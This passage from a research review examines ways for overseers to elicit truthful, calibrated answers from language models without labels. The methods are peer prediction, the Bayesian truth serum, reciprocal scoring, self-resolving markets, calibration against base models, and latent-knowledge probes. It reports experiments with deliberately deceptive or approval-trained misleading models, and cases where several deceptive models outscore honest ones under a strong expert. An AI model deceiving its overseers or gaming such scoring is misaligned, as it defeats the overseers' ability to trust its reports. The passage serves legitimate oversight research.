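Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers by repeatedly redrawing one answer given all the others. A sharpness setting controls how strongly the draws favour coherent sets. At a sharpness of 1, mayonnaise with both appears in 30 percent of draws, which matches the model's own probability. This rises to 68 percent at a sharpness of 4 and 98 percent at 10. The most coherent solution is a fixed list with one answer per question, so it leaves out the model's 70 percent chance of being wrong about the sauces.

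The main theorem gives a minimum accuracy that a method will very probably reach if it fits some labelled examples while favouring coherent answers. This minimum is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues consider only very unlucky outcomes in the proof, which they call a strong assumption, and they note that the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not do best in typical cases. The theory also assumes that the order in which a model is given the answers makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. They conjecture, with an informal argument, that favouring coherence can achieve the same result without a separate term for labelled examples.

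A test of the method on school mathematics problems used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 100 unlabelled problems in each of 100 runs. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds of redrawing. Accuracy in the best round of each run, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9 percent, but an overseer would need labels to know when to stop.

The theory guarantees much less about stated probabilities, because a minimum accuracy doesn't limit calibration error. An overseer could keep the sharpness at 1 and count how often each answer appears, but in theory this only recovers the pretrained model's own probabilities, including any miscalibration. The accuracy guarantee is also only as good as the pretrained model's representation of the truth. That model learned from human text, where a common misconception can fit well with everything else people write.

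## Can other models supply the missing check?

Repeated answers from one model tend to share its mistakes, but a different model may make different ones. An overseer without an answer key can reward a model when its answers help predict other models' answers, or adjust its probabilities to fit those of a better-calibrated model. Both methods have worked in experiments on questions with known answers, but neither can detect a mistake that all the models make.

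### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match, as an early computer game did to collect labels for images. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains why this doesn't reveal what only one of them knows. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will type only "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

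Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose a quarter of the papers sent to a journal are sound, and each reviewer likes 60 percent of sound papers and 20 percent of unsound ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should see a 50 percent chance that it is sound and a 40 percent chance that a second reviewer will like it. For a reviewer who dislikes the paper, the figures are 14 and 26 percent.

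If the editor paid for matching verdicts, a reviewer who liked the paper would do better to say "dislike", since the second reviewer will probably dislike it. Under peer prediction, the editor instead converts each verdict into a probability that the second reviewer will like the paper, 40 percent for "like" and 26 percent for "dislike". The editor then scores that forecast against the second reviewer's verdict with a Brier penalty. If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who likes the paper expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.26 for lying. One who dislikes it expects 0.19 for honesty and 0.21 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others tell the truth.

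But there is another equilibrium, in which every reviewer says "dislike" without reading the paper. Each then receives a penalty of only 0.07, whereas honest reviewers receive 0.21 on average. A reviewer who said "like" instead would receive 0.16, so no one has a reason to switch. Researchers call such an equilibrium uninformative because the reports don't depend on the papers.

The honest equilibrium also depends on strong assumptions. The reviewers must start from the same beliefs about papers in general, and two reviewers with the same impression of a paper must draw the same conclusion. The editor must know all the percentages in the example to convert the verdicts into forecasts.

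### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) spares the editor from having to know those percentages. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share).

The average here is geometric, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose a large crowd of the same reviewers reads one paper. Those who like it predict that 40 percent of the crowd will like it, and those who dislike it predict 26 percent.

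| The paper is | Share who like it | Average prediction | Score for "like" | Score for "dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 34% | +0.58 | −0.49 |
| Unsound | 20% | 28% | −0.34 | +0.12 |

A reviewer who likes the paper thinks the two rows are equally likely, so "like" has an expected score of 0.12 and "dislike" has −0.19. Honesty has the higher expected score even though this reviewer expects to be in the minority. A reviewer who dislikes the paper expects to score 0.03 for saying so and −0.21 for lying.

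The serum still assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, and Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often don't. It also has dishonest equilibria in which people score at least as well as in the honest one. The original version needs a large crowd, although later versions work with as few as two people. Its main drawback for training calibration is that it handles only categorical answers, so it can't directly reward a stated probability.

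### What people did in experiments

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet. In the first experimental test of peer prediction, in 2014, online workers played a very simple version for many rounds. They quickly settled on false reports that paid more than the truth, and they were less honest than workers who received a flat fee. The experiment favoured the flat fee, because workers could see the possible payments, which made cheating easy, and because telling the truth took no effort. But a model in RL is in much the same position, since it also plays many rounds and shifts towards whatever earned the most reward.

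Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum provide little evidence about its payments, because the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Telling people this works well. In one experiment, participants said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings when nothing was at stake, and 47 percent when they had been told that honesty earns the most. They gave 44 percent when the donations were real. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that the claim can be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and the serum's other assumptions hold.

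One experiment left out the reassurance and showed participants only their scores. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. This is closer to how a reward acts on a model, but it is a single experiment.

### Forecasting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, adapted the idea to numerical forecasts of things nobody will observe, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. They divide experienced forecasters into two teams and pay each person for getting close to the other team's median forecast.

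This too has bad equilibria. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the careful modelling, and expects careful modelling to lead everyone to the same number, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium.

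Another problem is information that only one person has, as with the lynx. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This calculation would not apply to 50 copies of one language model, because their chances would not be independent.

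In a randomised experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| What determined the prize | Error of central forecasts | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to a panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
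| Closeness to real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Predicting the panel worked almost as well as predicting the outcomes, though the small gap in the last column was statistically significant. However, participants were predicting a panel of 17 superforecasters, not each other, and the superforecasters were themselves competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Lehmann points out that participants may have assumed the panel's forecasts would be very close to the truth. The experiment therefore shows that people will work hard to predict a trustworthy panel, but not how to get such a panel for questions that never resolve.

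In a second study, two teams did predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how COVID-19 deaths in the United States would change under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

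Both groups also forecast total deaths, which anyone could later check. Their pooled median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021, nearly three times the forecast for that whole year. Skilled and mostly honest forecasters can therefore agree closely on one part of a problem while sharing a badly wrong view of another.

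Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, later proposed reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that never needs an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and most forecasters earn money by having moved the market towards it. If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the probability from p to q earns

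r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For example, moving the probability from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80 percent and loses 0.09 if it is 50 percent.

The problem is that forecasters can influence the forecast they are scored against. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster is rewarded for being close to the next person's forecast. The forecaster believes an event is 49 percent likely but announces 99 percent. The next person knows very little, trusts the announcement and also says about 99 percent. The lie improves the first forecaster's score from −0.693 to −0.055, because agreeing on a near-certainty scores better than agreeing on an even chance.

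To prevent this, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Anyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is then at least k steps away from it, and the information that arrives in between reduces the effect of a lie. Suppose each forecaster has a clue that points the right way 70 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, 45 such forecasters are enough that the final forecast a liar expects, on average, is within one percentage point of the liar's true belief.

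The market also removes the incentive to give uninformative reports. If everyone repeats the same number, forecasters after the first don't move the market, so they earn nothing. Other dishonest equilibria remain, such as one where all the forecasters swap "yes" and "no".

The proof requires forecasters to be rational, start with the same beliefs, and have clues that are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. Forty-five people who read the same article don't meet the last condition. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call testing the market the most important next step.

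### A small model that scores larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. One answer serves as the source and another as the target, and a separate model, the expert, predicts the target with and without seeing the source. The source earns

ln P(target given source) − ln P(target),

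where both probabilities are the expert's. If reading the source raises the probability of the target answer from 20 to 50 percent, the source earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10 percent, the source loses 0.69. Every answer takes a turn as source and as target, and a model's score adds up what it earns as the source. The reasoning is that someone who can solve a problem can often also guess where others will go wrong, so a good answer helps to predict a bad one more than the reverse.

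If all the models and experts start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Giving the same answer to every question is no longer rewarded, because the expert can already predict that answer, so the source adds no information. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different starting beliefs, provided there are many varied models and experts, but neither theorem rules out collusion.

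The training experiment started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been made dishonest by training on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. This model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B supplied the answers, one of them under instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. There were 37,079 questions across 85 subjects, and the training did not use their correct answers.

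This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly. Training an ordinary Llama model in the same way had little effect. The method can therefore undo dishonesty introduced by training, but there is no sign that it makes an honest model more accurate.

Peer prediction was also good at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was much weaker. Models that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage to its prediction. They found the same pattern with a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which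 had learned to mislead people without being told to.

A stronger expert can make the method fail. This table shows how well the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or rater | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
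| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. All the correlations look low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. When the researchers averaged by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 overall, but it ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers. The overseer therefore still needs some labels, and has to assume that the best expert on those tasks is also the best on tasks that can't be checked.

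The number of deceptive models also matters. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

None of these experiments measured calibration. The models wrote answers of 300 to 1,000 words, and most of the text the expert had to predict was reasoning. A stated confidence of "70 percent" is a few characters long, so it would hardly affect the score. To train calibration this way, an overseer would have to score the probability separately from the rest of the answer.

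### Correcting one model with another

An overseer can use a better-calibrated model to show that another model's probabilities are wrong, even when nobody knows the outcomes. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts whether an investment will double in value. It gives a probability of 10 percent in half the cases and 70 percent in the other half, for an average of 40 percent. A reference model that is known to be calibrated always gives 50 percent, so half of the investments must double. The first model's average is ten points too low, so it can't be calibrated. A trader could profit from the disagreement between the two models, much as a Dutch book exploits inconsistencies within a single model.

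The remedy is to change the first model's probabilities as little as possible until they fit the reference. This is a projection onto the set of forecasts that could be calibrated alongside the reference. Under the Brier score, the smallest change that raises the average to 50 percent adds ten points to each forecast, giving 20 and 80 percent. This lowers the Brier penalty by exactly 0.01 in any world where the reference is calibrated. The table shows three of those worlds.

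| How often the investments double in the two halves | Penalty for 10% and 70% | Penalty for 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The corrected forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the first row. In the last row, the model mistakes good investments for bad ones and vice versa, and the correction can't reveal this. Always forecasting 50 percent, as the reference does, would score 0.25 in every row. The guarantee is therefore only that the model improves, perhaps only slightly.

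Kong and colleagues prove that a correction guaranteed to help exists if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. Two models are mutually calibrated if both would be calibrated under some pattern of outcomes consistent with how often each pair of forecasts occurs. If the reference had always forecast 40 percent, the two models would have been mutually calibrated, and the overseer would have had no grounds for any change, even though the first model could still have had the good and bad investments reversed.

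A reference model that varies its forecasts puts more constraints on the correction, because the corrected forecasts must fit the reference separately in each group of cases. The overseer can find the correction using only the two models' forecasts on a set of unlabelled questions, and can then apply it to the first model's forecasts without the reference.

### Base models as references

A base model is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Base models are often less accurate than the assistants made from them, but better calibrated. Kong and colleagues used the base versions of three 8-billion-parameter models to correct the confidences of the assistant versions. The table below shows ECE on MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam, and on CommonsenseQA. For the last column, they used correct answers to fit a single adjustment to all the confidences.

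| Model and test | Base | Assistant | Corrected without labels | Adjusted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| LLaMA-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| LLaMA-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
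| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The correction cut calibration error by 47 to 87 percent, lowered the Brier score in all six cases and left accuracy almost unchanged. It did better than the adjustment that used labels in half the cases. It did worst on LLaMA-3.1, whose base model gave low confidence unusually often and so provided poorer information.

Kong and colleagues also tried a reference that contains no knowledge. They shuffled each question's options and used a dummy model that gave every position the same probability. This reference is certain to be calibrated, because shuffling puts the right answer in each position equally often. An overseer could use it even on multiple-choice questions that nobody can answer. But it reduced ECE much less than the base models did, so most of the benefit came from references whose calibration shuffling can't guarantee.

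Other methods also use the calibration of base models. DACA uses only questions where the base model and the assistant give the same answer, and lowers the assistant's confidence until it is close to the base model's. It was clearly better than Kong and colleagues' method on LLaMA-3.1, with an ECE of 0.045 on MMLU-Redux. BaseCal either has the base model score the assistant's answers or learns to convert the assistant's internal state into a form the base model's output layer can use. Neither method has a guarantee like the one for the projection.

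The method behind that guarantee also needs a manageable list of possible reports, which multiple-choice tests provide. Kong and colleagues warn that open-ended answers may require too much computation, and many uncheckable questions are open-ended.

### When the reference is miscalibrated

In the investment example, the correction helps only if the reference's average is closer to the truth than the first model's. Suppose the reference still says 50 percent but the investments double less often:

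| How often investments really double | Effect of the correction on the Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 better |
| 45% | No change |
| 40% | 0.01 worse |
| 30% | 0.03 worse |

For the general case, Kong and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least A − B√ε, where A is the improvement that a perfect reference would guarantee, ε is the reference's calibration error, and B depends on how far the correction moves the forecasts. Because of the square root, cutting the reference's error to a quarter only halves the amount subtracted. The experiments suggest that an imperfect reference can still be useful, since none of the base models was perfectly calibrated.

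But the overseer has to know that the reference model is better calibrated. Kong and colleagues advise using the method only with prior knowledge of the models or a small labelled set to compare them on. In their experiments, that evidence came from the same kinds of question as the test. On uncheckable questions, the overseer would have to assume that the base model is still better calibrated than the assistant, which raises the same transfer problem for the base model.

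One reason to doubt that assumption is that a base model learns how often people write something. On exam questions, most of what people write about the answer is correct, so predicting the text also means predicting the truth. But suppose 90 percent of the texts on some unsettled question support one answer, and answers with that much support turn out to be right only 60 percent of the time. A base model that gives the answer 90 percent confidence matches the texts exactly but is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

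### Mistakes that the models share

Agreement among models can be strong evidence, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose ten models each judge claims correctly 70 percent of the time, and half of the claims are true. If their mistakes are independent, a claim that all ten accept is 99.98 percent likely to be true. If all ten learned their view from the same textbook, it is only 70 percent likely to be true. The overseer sees the same ten verdicts in both cases. In a self-resolving market, forecasters who wrongly assumed independence would push the price close to certainty, and the market would pay them for it.

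Each model in this example could still be honest. Peer prediction is meant to get models to report what they believe, and if none of them has evidence against the textbook, their honest reports will share its mistakes. If one model does have such evidence, peer prediction would in theory still reward it for dissenting, as long as the expert had learned that other models usually give the textbook answer even when one dissents. A small expert may not have learned this. It may treat the dissent as evidence that the target will dissent too, predict the target's answer badly, and so give the dissenting model a low score. The dissenting model might avoid this by also explaining the common mistake, which would help the expert predict that the target will make it.

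The Bayesian truth serum's comparison of actual and predicted answers can sometimes expose a mistaken majority. Suppose 95 percent of models would accept a certain kind of claim if it were true, and 70 percent would accept it if it were false. Models that know these rates will predict an acceptance rate between the two. If 70 percent then accept the claim, that is lower than predicted, which suggests that the claim is false even though most models accept it. This works only because the truth of the claim affects how many models accept it. If 95 percent would accept it either way, their answers contain no information about whether it is true.

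Correction by a base model is especially vulnerable, because the assistant began as that same model. If both assign a probability of 90 percent to each claim in a group where 40 percent are true, they are mutually calibrated and the method changes nothing. If later training has taught the assistant to assign 40 percent instead, the method raises its forecasts back to the base model's 90 percent, which increases the average Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.49.

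An overseer can measure how often models make the same mistakes on checkable questions, and give their agreement less weight the more often this happens. It can also choose models with different developers and training data. But the rate of shared mistakes may be higher on uncheckable questions, because nobody has been able to correct those mistakes in the texts the models learned from.

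## Can truth be read from inside a model without labels?

Models that learned from the same texts can share a mistake that comparing their answers won't reveal. But a model that repeats a common misconception may still represent in its activations that the claim is false. If a probe could read that, the overseer could use its output in place of ground truth. Researchers have used unlabeled data to find directions in activations that track truth. They can't yet reliably tell such a direction from one that tracks something else, such as the opinion of a person in the prompt. The probes' outputs also aren't calibrated probabilities.

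### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the steps are:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
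2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last word. The model itself does not change.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the clearest difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Call the number for the "Yes" version p⁺ and the number for the "No" version p⁻.
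5. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The probe's weights are the ones that minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the second term requires one of the numbers to be close to 0.

The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed also gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate, so they used the correct answers to make one choice per test. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels, using statements joined with "and".

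Across five models and ten question sets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7 percent. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording.

The test most relevant to honesty put a series of wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The drop may mean that UnifiedQA gave wrong answers while still representing the right ones internally. It may also have come from the unfamiliar format, because Burns and colleagues noticed that a series of correct answers affected the models in much the same way.

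### What the loss does to uncertainty

The loss favours certainty whatever the evidence. These are its values for several pairs of outputs:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, the honest outputs are 0.5 and 0.5, which have the highest loss in the table, while certainty in either direction has zero loss. If the evidence supports "yes" at 70 percent, exaggerating to 90 percent cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0.01. CCS does not use outcomes, so it does not penalize confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, which does use outcomes, the same exaggeration would raise the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, because the score heavily penalizes a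 confident "yes" when the answer turns out to be "no".

The second row shows another flaw. A probe that can't tell the two answers apart does best by giving both 0.4, even though they then add up to only 0.8, because the second term rewards a number close to 0 but not one close to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses a symmetrical version that rewards both. Under that version, 0.6 and 0.6 do as well as 0.4 and 0.4, and both pairs still beat 0.5 and 0.5. The averaging in the last step turns any of these pairs back into 0.5.

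A real probe applies the same weights to every question, so training can't set each output separately, but it can make all the weights larger. Suppose the two activations in each pair are mirror images, so that the outputs always add up to 1. Multiplying the weights by ten then moves an output of 0.6 to 0.98 without changing which answer the probe favours, and the loss falls. When a probe is trained on labels, larger weights eventually raise the loss, because they also make its wrong answers more confident. In CCS, larger weights raise the loss only on pairs where the probe rates both versions as probably true or both as probably false. The confidence of the outputs therefore depends partly on incidental choices, such as how long training runs.

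It is safer to treat CCS's output as a score that may help rank claims than as a probability. An overseer could convert the scores into probabilities by checking how often claims with each score are true, but that requires labelled questions, and conversions fitted on easy questions transfer poorly to harder ones. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities as future work. Farquhar and colleagues mention a modified version of CCS, by Fry and others, that was more accurate even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. This is another reason not to read the outputs as degrees of belief.

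### Many features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of a question can yield a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, though Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do this. For example, a probe could output 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Its loss would be zero, the lowest possible, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

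Their second theorem covers less extreme probes. Reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the symmetrical loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and so do the reversed outputs, 0.2 and 0.7. A probe that is right about everything therefore has the same loss as one that reverses those answers on any one topic.

These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that such probes can be linear or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect that feature to be truth.

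Their experiments support this. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly, and the result depended on the random numbers that training started from. Two simpler methods also found the added word, including principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

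In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. An instruction-tuned version of another model was less affected until the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In the third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included no opinion on what the topic was, but it described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given for companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA was mostly unaffected.

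The Alice result may be partly reasonable. A reader who hears that an expert thinks a review is positive should become more confident that it is, unless the reader knows the opinion is random. This reasoning doesn't justify the "Banana" result. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs at all. In the second experiment, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

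CCS also agreed with PCA more often than expected from their accuracies, although PCA does not use consistency. In the original experiments, PCA was right 70.1 percent of the time, close to the 71.2 percent for CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from pairing each statement with its negation, and little from its loss function.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features in a model that behave like truth are few enough for people to examine each one and pick the right one, because predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing what many different groups believe. The beliefs of a political party or a superstitious person are also consistent across negations. A probe could therefore find a very consistent representation of what people would think, which is another form of the human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

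### Removing the distraction

One remedy is to change the normalization. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out that CCS removes only the most prominent difference within each pair, the one between the two final words, and relies on truth being the next most prominent. Their method sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. If one cluster contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, subtracting each cluster's average removes the difference between the two groups.

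This works only if the clusters form around the distraction. If they formed around the correct answers, the same subtraction would remove the information about truth. In a later test that added a professor's opinion to mathematics problems, the method did not noticeably improve the accuracy of either CCS or PCA.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious response, internal coherence maximization, which requires more than consistency across negations. If a set of true-or-false labels follows one concept that the model understands, the model should be able to predict each label from the others. Labels based on the number of words in a question would fail this test, unless the model detected the pattern.

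The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels, each given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets how much predictability counts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labelled "true". Without the check for contradictions, the method could label every claim "true", which would make the labels easy to predict.

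For example, the four claims to be labelled might be that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled "true", which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set "false, true, false, true" should score highest, because a model given the label that honesty is more harmless can predict that correct code will be labelled more harmless too.

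Trying every set of labels is impossible for thousands of claims, so the search labels one claim at a time. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. The search needs only two to four steps per claim on average.

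Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table shows how accurate these models were on new questions. The labels in the last column are correct answers, except for Alpaca, where each comes from a single human judge.

| Task | Asked directly | CCS | Coherence maximization | Trained on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? (GSM8K) | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
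| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Five human annotators averaged only 60 percent on the blog task, so human labels could not have taught the ability that the method found. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so the result there addresses the objection about human beliefs. The most coherent labels usually matched the truth rather than the misconceptions. But TruthfulQA dates from 2021, and its answers may have been in the Llama models' pretraining data. Wen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because the models did so badly when asked directly.

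The method fails when the relevant concept isn't already salient to the model. In one test, the researchers preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The resulting labels were no better than guesses, because a good poem needn't mention the sun. An overseer who can't check the answers faces a similar problem, since the method finds a concept that fits the request and that the model uses readily, which may not be the concept the overseer meant.

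It also doesn't produce probabilities. A claim the model finds 60 percent likely and one it is sure of both get the label "true". Wen and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, and the theory of coherence optimization gives guarantees only for accuracy. The log-probabilities inside the score can't be used instead, because the search chooses the labels that make them high. The score, like the CCS loss, is better when the model is more certain.

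### What happens when another feature stands out

Most tests of these methods used questions where truth was probably the most prominent feature. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests where it was not. They compared unsupervised elicitation with easy-to-hard generalization. Unsupervised elicitation, which includes CCS, uses only unlabelled examples of the hard task. Easy-to-hard generalization trains on labelled examples of an easy task, in the hope that what is learned carries over to the hard one. In this case, a probe was trained on comparisons of two numbers.

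They replaced coherence maximization with a method that takes less compute and has similar accuracy. In this method, a model labels some examples, then labels them again with its first labels in the prompt. None of the methods could use written reasoning to judge a claim.

In the first test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and asked whether the first was better. They then attached an irrelevant feature to one solution at random.

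| Added feature | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor gives the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because, of the three features, it is the most prominent to the model. As with Alice, some of the effect could be sensible deference, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the professor was right only half the time.

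That explanation doesn't fit their second test, which used public statements collected by a fact-checking site. Each statement had labels for accuracy and political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched the political labels better. An overseer without labels would have received political classifications presented as judgments of truth.

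The same thing happened with comments on news articles. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. The exception was the method in which the model rereads its own labels.

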